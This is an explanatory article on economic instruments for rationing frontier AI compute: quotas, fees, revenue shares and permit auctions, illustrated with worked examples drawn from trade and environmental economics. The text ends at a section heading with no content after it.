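# Quotas, Fees, Revenue Shares and Auctions for Rationing Frontier AI Compute

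## What is being rationed, and with which instruments?

Frontier AI compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union attaches extra legal obligations to models trained with very large amounts of compute. A government rations compute when it limits how much some buyers can get or raises what they must pay. It can cap the quantity, set a charge, or combine the two. Economists have long compared these tools in other markets, such as imports and carbon emissions.

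### Frontier compute as a point of control

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. The usual reference chip is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000. Training a model means adjusting it against large amounts of data, in one long run on many chips together. Inference means running the finished model for its users. Both need the same kind of hardware, at a scale few organisations can afford. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), based on a dataset of more than 500 systems, reports that the leading ones have over 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars in hardware and use as much power as a medium-sized city.

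*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for governing AI by regulating chips. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects that sellers can refuse to deliver and officials can count. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they consume so much power, and very few firms make the chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three firms make most of their high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

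Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms let developers achieve more with less compute, and that some narrow models could be dangerous despite needing little of it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, objects that this threshold is fixed while the training compute of frontier systems has doubled roughly every six months. Developers may also get around a threshold by distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one) or by spreading the work over several sites.

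The proxy is also too broad. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to uses such as recommender systems, biology and robotics, which a cap on all AI chips would also restrict. The case for rationing compute is that regulators can count it, and it is strongest where danger grows with scale.

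### Stock, flow and the unit of account

The stock of compute is all the capacity installed at a given time. The flow is what sellers ship, or cloud companies rent out, over a given period. Most rules apply to the flow, but what a developer or a country can do depends on the stock.

Adding up different chips requires a common unit. Analysts often use the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, so the two units mostly agree. The conversions below use chip specifications and the ratios that Epoch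 AI uses in its sales data.

| Chip | H100-equivalents | TPP (approx.) | Chips that fit in a quota of 100 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 (designed for China) | 0.15 | 2,400 | 42,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 15,800 | 6,300 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 37,000 | 2,700 |

The choice of unit matters because the number of chips and their total computing power are both growing fast, but at different rates. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Performance per chip has risen about 1.6 times a year. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) reports that in a single quarter, the number of Google TPU chips shipped rose about 65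 percent while their total computing power doubled.

Suppose a government allows a country an amount of compute equal to 10 percent of the world's new compute this year, and does not change that amount in later years. If it sets the cap in TPP, the country's share falls to 4 percent after one year and 1.6 percent after two, at current growth rates. If it sets the cap in chips, and buyers always take the newest model, the same cap allows 1.6 times as much compute next year, so the share falls more slowly, to 6.4 percent and then to about 4 percent.

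Even a fixed amount of TPP does not correspond to a fixed amount of AI work. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares the installed stock of 8-bit compute, which grew 2.6 times, with the capacity to run AI agents, which grew 4.6 times. Each unit of compute in the stock could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. A chip's usefulness depends partly on its memory and its links to other chips, which TPP does not measure. A fixed cap in TPP therefore gets tighter each year relative to what everyone else is buying, but looser in the amount of work it allows the buyer to do. Which effect matters depends on whether the government cares about a rival's relative position or its absolute capability.

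Charges also drift, because computation per dollar has roughly doubled every two and a half years. A fee fixed in dollars per unit of TPP would therefore roughly double as a share of the price over the same period.

Limits on new chip shipments are more powerful when the stock of chips is growing fast. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and few chips retire, the last year's deliveries make up 60 percent of it, and the last two years' deliveries 84 percent. A limit on new shipments therefore soon covers most of the chips a country would otherwise have had. It doesn't affect chips already delivered, which will matter for longer if growth slows. Some delivered chips may also not be in use yet. Epoch AI put cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but estimated that only about 16 million were running, or 12 million if installation takes two quarters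 instead of one.

### Five instruments on one picture

A graph for a hypothetical importing country has the number of chips along the bottom and the price per chip up the side. To keep the arithmetic easy, competing sellers in this example will supply any number of chips at $30,000 each, so the supply line is flat. Buyers would take 100,000 chips at that price and 1,000 fewer for every $300 increase, so the demand line slopes down. With no rule in place, the lines cross at 100,000 chips.

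A *quota* is a fixed maximum quantity. A quota of 50,000 chips is a vertical line on the graph at that quantity. There, buyers would pay $45,000 for one more chip, which is $15,000 more than it costs to supply. The quota rent, which somebody will collect, is that gap multiplied by the quantity sold.

A *license fee* is a fixed charge per chip, or per unit of compute, for permission to sell or use it. A fee of $15,000 raises the supply line to $45,000, where buyers take 50,000 chips. This matches the price and quantity under the quota, but only because the government knew the demand line. If it had misjudged demand, the fee would have led to a different quantity, while the quota would have led to a different price.

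A *revenue share* is a percentage of the sale price. A seller who needs to keep $30,000 must charge $30,000 divided by one minus the share. At 25 percent, the rate the United States chose for certain chips bound for China, the price rises to $40,000 and sales fall to about 66,700. Cutting sales to 50,000 would take a share of one third. Because the charge is proportional to the price, it is larger in dollars on expensive chips than on cheap ones.

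In a *permit auction*, the government restores the cap of 50,000 and sells the right to each unit to the highest bidders, who should be willing to pay up to $15,000 per unit. *Tradable permits*, or cap-and-trade, keep the same cap but let holders resell their permits. The government may auction the permits or give them away at the start, and resale then moves them towards whoever values them most and produces a visible price. The government can also set a floor and a ceiling on that price (a price collar), which turns the cap into a mix of cap and fee.

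The picture is idealized in two ways. First, Nvidia accounted for over 66 percent of AI computing capacity in use in late 2025, so the main seller has considerable power over its price. Second, a flat supply line is wrong for the world as a whole, though it may be tolerable for one small market. Memory makers could not keep up with demand in late 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30 percent in 2026. When total output can hardly rise, a chip that one country is not allowed to buy goes to a customer elsewhere. A modest fee on every chip worldwide might then come largely out of sellers' margins and barely change the number made.

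### Where a government can apply them

Any of the five could attach to the sale of a chip, its export, the rental of computing time, or a training run.

Chip sales are the easiest to count because few companies design the chips. But the seller does not know what the buyer will do with them, and the buyer is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a charge on chips reaches them only through their rent. Export licenses also let a government treat destinations differently, as the American country caps of 2025 did. Ansari points out that export controls depend on being able to check the end user after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, and that the controls themselves provide neither ability.

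Rental is a closer measure of actual use. Cloud companies already log chip-hours for billing, and Ansari rates these records as a monitoring tool that governments could use today. But a customer can split its work among several providers, and a company that owns its data center may never appear in these records.

A training run is the closest to what regulators fear, and the hardest to measure. The relevant quantity is the total number of operations, rather than the rate at which they are performed. At its peak 8-bit speed, a single H100 would need about 160 years to perform 10^25 operations. Ten thousand of them would need six days, and longer in practice, since chips seldom run at their peak. An inspector who sees ten thousand chips in a building therefore knows little about whether a given run passed 10^25 operations. The EU, American and British arrangements that Ansari reviews all relied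 on developers' own figures. Meters built into the chips could replace those figures, but he cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be present in enough chips.

### What the government wants

The right instrument depends on the purpose, and governments have several.

One goal of rationing compute is to deny it to a rival. Success then depends on how much compute the rival obtains in total, and a cap directly limits the part it can obtain lawfully. Another goal is to slow AI development as a whole. An export quota does this poorly if the chips refused for export go to domestic developers instead. Slowing development overall would require a limit on total chip production, or on large training runs wherever they happen.

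Raising money conflicts with both. In the example above, a fee of $15,000 on 50,000 chips brings in $750 million. A fee of $27,000 would serve denial much better by cutting sales to 10,000 chips, but it would bring in only $270 million. A finance ministry and a defence ministry would therefore choose different fees.

A government may also want to protect supply for its own companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the United States licenses exports to China of the H200, a more advanced Nvidia chip than the H20, only if they do not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to US customers. Finally, a government may want to encourage safety by making compute cheaper or easier to get for developers who take more care.

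People will respond to a rationing rule whatever its aim, and their responses strongly affect whether it works. Leakage is lawful activity that moves to where the rule does not apply, as when a Chinese company that cannot import a chip rents the same chip in a third country. Smuggling is the unlawful movement of controlled chips to a restricted buyer. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

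An ordinary cap or fee gives developers no direct incentive to make their models less dangerous, because a careful developer and a reckless one pay the same for the same chip. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes tradable permits for high-stakes training runs. A developer would need permits equal to its compute times a risk multiplier informed by independent evaluations. If good safeguards lowered the multiplier from 1 to 0.8, the developer would save a fifth of its permit bill, so the reward for safety would rise and fall with the permit price. Christoph accepts that "compute is not harm" and that developers might split their workloads to stay below the threshold. Unlike an ordinary quota, his scheme also needs an evaluator who can tell a safer developer from a less safe one.

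## When do a cap and a charge have the same effect, and who gets the money?

In the example above, a quota of 50,000 chips and a fee of $15,000 led to the same sales at the same price. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati proved in 1965 that this holds for imports in general, provided every market is competitive. If a country replaces a tariff with a quota equal to the amount it imported under that tariff, the domestic price will exceed the import price by exactly the old tariff. Economists call that gap the quota's implicit tariff.

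The AI chip market does not meet the proof's conditions, because one company sells most of the chips and nobody knows next year's demand. The dominant seller matters most for who gets the money, because it can keep a cap from having any effect and an auction from raising any revenue.

### With many sellers, only the money differs

A new example has a wider gap between what a chip costs and what buyers will pay. Demand is

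P = 50 − 0.05Q,

where P is the price of a chip in thousands of dollars and Q is the number sold, in thousands. A chip costs $10,000 to supply, and competition keeps the price at cost. Setting P to 10 gives sales of 800,000 chips.

Now the government caps sales at 400,000 chips. Buyers will pay 50 − 20 = 30, or $30,000, for the last chip. That is $20,000 above cost, so the quota rent is $20,000 times 400,000, or $8 billion. A fee of $20,000 per chip also raises the price to $30,000 and limits sales to 400,000 chips, and it brings in the same $8 billion.

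Buyers lose the same amount under a cap as under a charge. A buyer's gain on each chip is the most they would have paid for it minus the price. These gains total $16 billion with no rule and $4 billion at a price of $30,000. Of the $12 billion buyers lose, $8 billion goes to whoever collects the rent or the fee. Nobody gets the other $4 billion, which is how much more than their cost the 400,000 chips that buyers no longer get would have been worth to them. Economists call this a deadweight loss, but a government trying to deny chips to a rival may see it as the purpose of the rule.

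A fee puts the $8 billion in the treasury. A permit auction does the same, because competing bidders will pay up to $20,000 per permit. If the government gives permits away, the money goes to their holders. Sellers with permits can charge $30,000 for a chip that costs $10,000. Importers with permits can buy the chip at $10,000 and either resell it at $30,000 or use it themselves. When importers hold the permits, the cap keeps out just as many chips, but companies in the restricted country keep $8 billion that an export fee would have taken from them, and they could spend it on developing their own chips.

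As in the earlier example, the match between the cap and the fee depends on the government knowing demand. If buyers become willing to pay $10,000 more per chip, the cap holds sales at 400,000 and the rent grows to $12 billion, while the fee lets sales rise to 600,000. Kreinin (1970), in *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas*, showed that such changes break the equivalence even under perfect competition. Kreinin concluded that the quota harms welfare more, but that ranking depends on counting additional imports as a benefit, which a government rationing compute may dispute.

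### One dominant seller

Suppose instead that a single company supplies the whole market, at the same cost of $10,000 per chip. To sell more, it has to lower its price on every chip, so the revenue from an additional sale (marginal revenue) is less than the price. With this demand line, marginal revenue is 50 − 0.1Q. The company sells 400,000 chips, the quantity at which marginal revenue equals its cost of 10. It charges $30,000 per chip and makes a profit of $8 billion.

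The cap and the fee were equivalent under competition, but they have different effects on a monopolist. A cap of 400,000 chips changes nothing, because the monopolist already sells that amount and keeps the $8 billion. A fee of $20,000 per chip raises the seller's cost to $30,000, which equals marginal revenue at 200,000 chips, so sales fall by half. The price rises to $40,000, the government collects $4 billion, and the seller's profit falls to $2 billion.

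Bhagwati's later paper, *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* (1968), shares its title with Kreinin's. It finds that when the foreign supplier is a monopolist, the implicit tariff under a quota is zero, although removing the quota would still change imports. In the example, a monopolist facing a cap of 200,000 charges $40,000 itself, which leaves no gap between the import price and the domestic price. An official who looked for such a gap would conclude that the cap had no effect, even though lifting it would double sales.

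The price wedge between restricted and open markets is also a misleading guide to the equivalent fee here. If the seller charges $30,000 in a similar market with no cap, the wedge is $10,000, but a fee would have to be $20,000 to cut sales as much as the cap does.

The implicit tariff instead overstates the fee that matches the cap when the importing country has a single buyer, such as a state trading company, and many foreign sellers. Under a cap of 200,000, that company buys at $10,000 and resells at $40,000, so the implicit tariff is $30,000. A fee of $30,000 would cut imports to 100,000. The fee that matches the cap is $20,000.

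A third case is a chipmaker inside the importing country. Suppose competing foreign sellers supply chips at $10,000 each, and one domestic firm has a production cost that starts at $10,000 per chip and rises by $100 with each thousand chips it makes. Under an import fee of $20,000 per chip, the domestic firm cannot charge more than $30,000, because its customers would import instead. It makes 200,000 chips and the country imports another 200,000. If a cap of 200,000 imports replaces the fee, customers cannot import more once the cap is reached, so the domestic firm can raise its price. It cuts its output to 150,000 chips and the price rises to $32,500. The country's total supply falls from 400,000 chips to 350,000, which helps a government trying to deny it chips, but the domestic firm's profit also rises from $2 billion to about $2.25 billion.

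### A fixed fee or a share of revenue

Return to the single foreign seller, and let the government take a share *s* of its revenue. The seller keeps only 1 − *s* of each dollar, so it stops selling where

(1 − *s*)(50 − 0.1Q) = 10, which gives Q = 500 − 100/(1 − *s*).

In 2025 the United States announced revenue shares of 15 and 25 percent for chips bound for China. Chip sales fall from 400,000 to about 382,000 at 15 percent and 367,000 at 25 percent. Even a 50 percent share leaves sales at 300,000.

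| Rule on a single seller | Chips sold | Price | Government receives | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a cap of 400,000 | 400,000 | $30,000 | 0 | $8.0 billion |
| 15 percent share | 382,000 | $30,900 | $1.8 billion | $6.2 billion |
| 25 percent share | 367,000 | $31,700 | $2.9 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 50 percent share | 300,000 | $35,000 | $5.25 billion | $2.25 billion |
| Fee of $10,000 | 300,000 | $35,000 | $3.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
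| Fee of $20,000 | 200,000 | $40,000 | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Cap of 200,000 | 200,000 | $40,000 | 0 | $6.0 billion |

Such large shares have so little effect because the seller behaves as if its cost had risen only from 10 to 10/(1 − *s*), as dividing both sides of the equation by 1 − *s* shows. At 25 percent that is a rise of about $3,300, so the share discourages sales no more than a fee of that size would. But the government collects a quarter of the price, or about $7,900 per chip. If chips cost nothing to make, no share below 100 percent would reduce sales, since the seller would still profit most from the quantity that brings in the most revenue.

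A revenue share reduces sales much more when the seller has a thin margin. If each chip cost $30,000, the monopolist would sell 200,000 chips at $40,000 each without a rule, and a 25 percent share would cut that to 100,000. So a revenue share on a high-margin seller raises money but barely limits quantity. In the original example, the share would have to be two thirds to limit quantity as much as the $20,000 fee does.

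The $10,000 fee and the 50 percent share are easier to compare, because both double the seller's effective cost to $20,000 and leave sales at 300,000 chips. The fee raises $10,000 per chip, or $3 billion in total. The share raises half of the $35,000 price, which is $17,500 per chip, or $5.25 billion in total. Under competition the price would have been $20,000, so the share would also have raised $10,000 per chip, and the two totals would have been equal.

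Under monopoly, a percentage tax always yields more revenue than a fixed tax per unit at the same price and quantity. Blackorby and Murty (2007), in *Unit Versus Ad Valorem Taxes*, trace this result from Cournot, who saw in 1838 that the two taxes needed different treatment, through Wicksell in 1896 to Suits and Musgrave, who gave the full proof in the 1950s.

The additional money comes entirely out of the seller's profit. In the example, government and seller together receive $7.5 billion under either charge. The 2008 version of *Unit Versus Ad Valorem Taxes* considers the whole economy. It finds that each person's income and purchases are the same under either tax if the government also taxes the monopolist's profit and returns all its revenue to consumers in equal lump sums. So the choice between the two taxes matters only to the extent that the government cannot, or will not, collect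 the profit another way.

A market with a few large sellers behaves similarly. Delipalla and Keen, in *The Comparison Between Ad Valorem and Specific Taxation under Imperfect Competition*, find that relying mainly on percentage taxes leads to relatively low consumer prices, high tax revenue and, if new firms cannot enter, low profits. They judge percentage taxes better for welfare, partly because these taxes discourage sales less. A regulator who wants fewer chips sold therefore has reason to prefer a fixed fee per chip. The 25 percent share raises $2.9 billion with sales of 367,000 chips, while a fee of about $9,500 per chip would raise the same amount with sales of 305,000.

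### Why an auction of permits may raise almost nothing

A government that caps quantity can recover the rent by auctioning the permits when sellers compete, as the $8 billion above shows, but it may not be able to when one seller is dominant. *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (Krishna 1990) shows that when a monopolist can charge each country a separate price, an auction of import licenses never raises any revenue.

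Suppose the government auctions permits to import 300,000 chips. At that quantity, a chip sells for $35,000 inside the country, so an importer will bid $35,000 minus the seller's price for each permit. If the seller left its price at $30,000, permits would sell for $5,000 each and the auction would raise $1.5 billion. But the seller can sell all 300,000 chips at $35,000, so it raises its price to that level and the permits become worthless. A forecaster who assumed competition, with chips available at their $10,000 cost, would have predicted $7.5 billion in revenue. This is why Krishna warns that revenue estimates based on competition are too high.

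Krishna finds that permit revenue can stay at zero even when chips can be resold between countries, as long as the quota is not far below what the country would have imported freely. Resale gives the seller a reason not to raise its price, because it must charge the same price everywhere and would lose customers elsewhere. But a small increase can still be worthwhile, as the example shows if we add a second, uncapped market, four times as large, whose buyers value chips in the same way. With no cap, the seller charges $30,000 in both markets. A cap of 380,000 chips in the first market raises the value of a chip there to $31,000, and the seller finds it worthwhile to charge that price in both, so the permits are worth nothing. Under a much tighter cap of 200,000, a chip is worth $40,000 in the capped market, but charging that much would lose the seller too many customers in the other one.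 Its best price is $31,250, so permits sell for $8,750 each and raise $1.75 billion.

In this example, the auction raises money only if the cap is below about 356,000 chips. A larger uncapped market would move that threshold closer to the free-trade level of 400,000. A chip designed for one country, such as the H20, probably moves it further below that level, because a separate product makes it easier to charge a separate price. Krishna's 1988 companion paper on oligopoly, published in final form in 1993, finds that even with a few foreign sellers rather than one, license sales raise nothing unless the quota is quite restrictive.

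One remedy, proposed in Krishna's *Making Altruism Pay in Auction Quotas*, is to give the seller part of the auction revenue. The seller then loses some of that revenue if it raises its price, because a higher price makes the permits less valuable. With a cap of 350,000 in the two-market example, an ordinary auction raises about $110 million. If the government promises the seller half of the proceeds, the seller lowers its price from about $32,200 to $31,100, permits become more valuable and the auction raises about $490 million. The government's half is about $245 million, more than twice what it gets when it keeps all the revenue from an ordinary auction.

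These results apply when importers buy the permits. A seller that must buy the permits itself cannot make them worthless by charging more for its chips. But a lone seller has no rival bidders, so it will pay only the government's minimum price, which makes the auction equivalent to a fee.

Combining a cap with a charge is simpler. With a cap of 200,000 chips and a 50 percent revenue share, 200,000 chips are sold at $40,000 each, and the government gets $4 billion and the seller $2 billion. The $20,000 fee gives the same figures. When the cap and the revenue share are combined, only the cap limits sales, so the government can set the share anywhere up to two thirds in this example to get the revenue it wants, without changing the number of chips sold.

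### What firms spend to win free licenses

Krueger argued in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) that when the government gives licenses away, firms use up resources competing for them, and this consumes much of the money the licenses would otherwise bring their holders. Gordon Tullock had made the same point about monopolies and tariffs in 1967, but Krueger coined the term "rent seeking".

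Krueger describes how competition for licenses depends on how officials hand them out. Some governments allocate them in proportion to each firm's productive capacity. A firm may build another plant while its existing one is partly idle, because the new plant would bring it more licenses. Other governments divide licenses in proportion to applications, and too many importers enter the trade, each too small to work efficiently. Where officials decide case by case, firms travel to the capital, move their offices there, hire officials' relatives or pay bribes.

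Similar things could happen with compute. If a government allocated chips according to data center capacity, companies would build data halls and reserve electricity before they had any chips to install. If it divided them among applicants, many subsidiaries would probably apply.

She estimates the waste with simple algebra. Let *w* be what a worker earns in the rest of the economy, *D* the number of workers who do the actual importing, and *R* the number who only chase licenses. People keep joining the import business until the average income there, counting those who fail to get a license, has fallen to *w*, so the total income of the business is *w* × (*D* + *R*). Of this, *wD* is what the importing work would have earned in an open market, and the remaining *wR* is the rent. The license seekers could also have earned *wR* in total by doing something useful, so the waste equals the whole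 rent, or slightly less if wages elsewhere would fall as those workers returned.

In the competitive chip market, full competition for free licenses triples the cost of the cap. Under the fee, buyers lose $12 billion, of which the government collects $8 billion and $4 billion is a loss to society. Under a cap with free and fully contested licenses, the whole $12 billion is a loss to society. Krueger concludes from the same reasoning that a complete ban on imports can be better than a mild quota, because a ban leaves nothing to compete for. She also concludes that when buyers will pay almost anything for the good, a quota does more damage because the rent is larger, while a tariff does less.

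Some of this spending, however, wastes nothing. A bribe moves money from a firm to an official, who can spend it just as the firm could. An auction payment is also a transfer, which is the main argument for auctioning licenses instead of giving them away. Spending is a loss to society only when it uses up labor, equipment or time, and even a data center built too early may be useful once chips arrive.

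Krueger anticipated the point about bribes. If officials who issue licenses can expect bribes, people will compete for those jobs by studying longer than they otherwise would to get the right credentials, or by staying unemployed while they wait for a post. She does not claim that every official is corrupt, only that the hope of a large windfall is enough to make people compete. Her argument only partly answers the point, because the competition for government jobs may not use up the full value of the bribes.

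How much of the rent firms actually burn depends on the contest. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, set out the standard model, in which spending works like buying lottery tickets. A firm that spends *e*, when all firms together spend *E*, wins a prize worth *V* with probability *e*/*E*. It keeps spending until one more dollar adds just one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *V*(*E* − *e*)/*E*² = 1. Adding this up over *n* identical firms gives

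*E* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

For a prize of $8 billion, two firms would together spend $4 billion, five would spend $6.4 billion and ten would spend $7.2 billion. As the number of firms grows, total spending approaches the full $8 billion, which is Krueger's complete waste. If the biggest spender always wins, any number of identical firms would together spend the full $8 billion on average.

Firms waste much less when their stakes are unequal. If a license is worth $8 billion to one firm and $2 billion to its only rival, the same model predicts total spending of $1.6 billion. Hillman and Long also report that Tullock was puzzled to see much less rent seeking than the size of the rents suggested. He suggested that voters and the press punish politicians who openly give privileges away, and that lobbying in rich democracies usually comes from groups whose members all benefit from success, so each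 member leaves the work to the others. Krueger estimated that rents from import licenses in India and Turkey were a substantial share of national income, but her figures measure the rents themselves, not what firms spent to win them.

For AI chips the number of serious contenders is small, so a loss equal to the entire rent is unlikely. With one dominant seller, the contest would also be more about which rule the government adopts than about who gets the licenses. In the table, a cap of 200,000 and a fee of $20,000 leave the same number of chips in the market. Compared with no rule, the cap costs the seller $2 billion in profit and the fee costs it $6 billion, so the seller has three times as much reason to lobby against the fee. Charging for access ends the competition for free licenses, but it gives the largest company in the market a strong motive to spend money on getting the charge lowered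 or replaced with a cap.

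## Which is the safer choice when the regulator does not know the costs or the dangers?

A government usually has to set its cap or fee before it knows how much buyers will pay for chips. If demand turns out higher than expected, it is usually best to allow somewhat more chips, but a cap keeps the number fixed and a fee lets buyers take too many.

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when a wrongly set fee does less damage than a wrongly set cap. The fee does better if the value of another unit falls faster than the harm from it rises, and the cap does better if the reverse is true. Economists have mostly used this result to argue for carbon taxes. The case for fees is less clear for AI compute, mainly because the same breakthrough can raise both the demand for chips and the danger from them.

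### Weitzman's formula applied to chips

Take the competitive market from the last section, where a chip costs $10,000 to supply. The marginal value of chips is what firms gain from one more after paying that cost:

marginal value = a + θ − bq

Here q is the number of chips in thousands, and values are in thousands of dollars per chip. The earlier demand line gives a = 40 and b = 0.05, so each additional thousand chips lowers the marginal value by $50. The letter θ (theta) is a surprise in demand that firms can see but the government cannot when it sets its rule. It averages zero and has standard deviation σ. Marginal harm, the damage to society from one more chip, is c + dq.

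The government aims for the quantity at which expected marginal value equals marginal harm. Suppose this is 400,000 chips, where both are $20,000. The government can cap sales at 400,000, or charge a fee of $20,000 per chip and expect sales of 400,000.

Under the fee, firms buy chips until the marginal value falls to $20,000, so a difference of θ between the actual and expected value of a chip changes sales by θ/b. If chips turn out to be worth $5,000 more than expected, firms buy 100,000 more.

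When demand is high, this flexibility lets firms buy θ/b additional chips. The first is worth θ more than the fee and the last is worth exactly the fee, so the average excess is θ/2 and the total gain is θ²/(2b). The gain is the same when demand is low by the same amount, because the chips that firms give up are worth less than the fee. The average gain over all surprises is σ²/(2b).

But harm per chip also changes with the number sold. If sales rise by θ/b, marginal harm rises by dθ/b, and the additional chips do half that much excess damage on average. The total is dθ²/(2b²), which averages dσ²/(2b²). Subtracting this from the gain leaves

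advantage of the fee = σ²(b − d)/(2b²).

With σ = 5, flexibility is worth $250 million. If d = 0.02, the variation in harm costs $100 million, so the fee is better by $150 million. If d = 0.10, the variation costs $500 million, so the cap is better by $250 million. A larger σ widens the gap between the fee and the cap but does not change which is better.

Uncertainty about harm alone is no reason to choose a cap over a fee. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, found that taxes, standards and auctioned rights all give the same expected surplus if only the harm is uncertain. Buyers respond to what a chip is worth to them and what it costs them, so bad news about its danger to others doesn't change sales under a cap or a fee.

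Uncertainty about demand matters most when b is small, because sales under a fee then swing widely. With d = 0.02, the fee's advantage never exceeds about $156 million at any value of b. But if b were 0.0125, a surprise of $5,000 either way would move sales to zero or to 800,000, and the fee would be $600 million worse than the cap. Weitzman noticed this asymmetry and thought many planners would prefer quantities as "better for avoiding very bad planning mistakes". He also showed that uncertainty about b itself favors the cap.

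The comparison so far assumes competition, and a dominant seller strengthens the case for a fee. A monopolist responds to higher demand partly by raising its price, so its sales rise only half as much as they would under competition. In the last section's example, a $20,000 fee held a monopolist to 200,000 chips. Compared with a cap of 200,000, and counting the seller's profit as a benefit, the fee is better by about $160 million if d = 0.02 and by about $60 million if d = 0.10. The cap is better only if d is above 0.15.

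### When demand and danger rise together

Now let marginal harm have a surprise of its own, η (eta). If θ and η tend to rise together, the fee lets in more chips exactly when each chip does more damage. Weitzman put the correction in a footnote, and Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, developed it. The fee's advantage changes by

−Cov(θ, η)/b,

where the covariance measures how strongly the two surprises move together. If harm per chip is $2,500 higher whenever demand is $5,000 higher, and lower by the same amount when demand is lower, the covariance is 12.5 and the correction is −$250 million. With d = 0.02, the fee's $150 million advantage becomes a $100 million advantage for the cap.

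Karp (2025), in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation*, gives a simpler form of the condition. With many firms, a fee is better only if d/b is less than 1 − 2λ, where λ is the expected rise in harm per chip for each dollar's rise in value. In the example d/b is 0.4, so the cap is better if harm is expected to rise by more than 30 cents per dollar. At 50 cents or more, the cap is better however slowly marginal harm rises with the number of chips.

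Stavins's example was ozone, which costs more to prevent on sunny days, when more people are outdoors breathing it. The link between cost and danger may be stronger for AI. A new training method that lets each chip do more useful work makes firms willing to pay more for chips, and may also let a malicious user do more with them. Li found a change of this kind, a rise in agentic work per unit of compute, but did not measure harm.

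The correlation could also be weak or negative. A surge in demand from recommender systems or drug discovery may add little danger per chip. Better safeguards could make chips both more valuable and less dangerous. If a more efficient method lets developers use fewer chips, demand falls as each chip becomes more dangerous, so under a fee, sales fall when they should. A regulator who expects surprises to come mainly from frontier AI research should assume a positive correlation, unless efficiency gains usually lead developers to buy fewer chips.

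### Harm that builds up over time

The basic formula treats each year separately. But a chip sold this year will still be running next year, so the harm depends largely on the stock of compute. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, extended the formula to problems of this kind, with climate change as their main case. They multiply d, now the slope of yearly harm against the stock, by a persistence factor. If that slope stays constant over time, the factor is

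(1 + r)/(1 + r − (1 − δ)²),

where r is the discount rate and δ the share of the stock that disappears each year.

If the compute stock depreciates by a quarter each year and the discount rate is 5 percent, the factor is about 2.15. With d = 0.02, the fee's advantage falls from $150 million to about $35 million. When demand surprises also carry over between years, mistakes accumulate and a second factor applies. With a carry-over of 0.8, the value Newell and Pizer use for carbon, this factor approaches 4 after some years, and the cap is clearly better.

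Newell and Pizer find that fees are much better than caps for carbon, even though persistence favors caps. One year of emissions is so small beside the stock in the atmosphere that marginal harm looks almost flat over any change a government could make in that year. They estimate that marginal benefits would have to be 7,300 times steeper for a one-year cap to do as well as a fee. More generally, they find that fees are better whenever the best policy cuts the flow by less than about 40 percent, unless the stock is less than 20 times the yearly flow or the slope of harm grows more than 10 percentage points a year faster than the slope of costs.

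Compute falls under the first exception, so the main reason for preferring carbon taxes to carbon caps does not carry over to chips. At recent growth rates, the last year's deliveries make up more than half of the stock. Slower growth would make little difference, because with steady sales the stock can never exceed 1/δ years of deliveries, which is four years if a quarter of the stock disappears annually.

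Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, dispute the conclusion even for carbon. Technology lasts, so an invention that makes emissions cheaper to cut today also reduces future emissions. The stock of carbon in the atmosphere will then be smaller, which makes a ton emitted today less harmful. The value of emitting a ton and the harm it does therefore move together, and a fee beats a quota only if d/b is less than 1 − 2φ, where φ is the shift in marginal harm divided by the shift in marginal value.

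The same mechanism would work in the other direction for chips. Firms will still be using a better training method next year, so they will buy more chips then too, which will enlarge the future stock. If marginal harm rises with the stock, a chip sold today becomes more harmful, even if the new method is no more dangerous than the one it replaced.

Slow adoption strengthens the effect, because today's demand then rises only a little while future demand rises a lot. In Karp and Traeger's main climate calibration, a cap is the better choice if firms adopt less than about 30 percent of an innovation within a five-year policy period, and they estimate actual adoption at roughly that share. When they lower their discount rate on future welfare from 1.5 to 0.5 percent, a cap is better in every case. AI methods probably spread faster than clean energy technology, which would weaken the effect for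 compute.

### Caps that firms can trade

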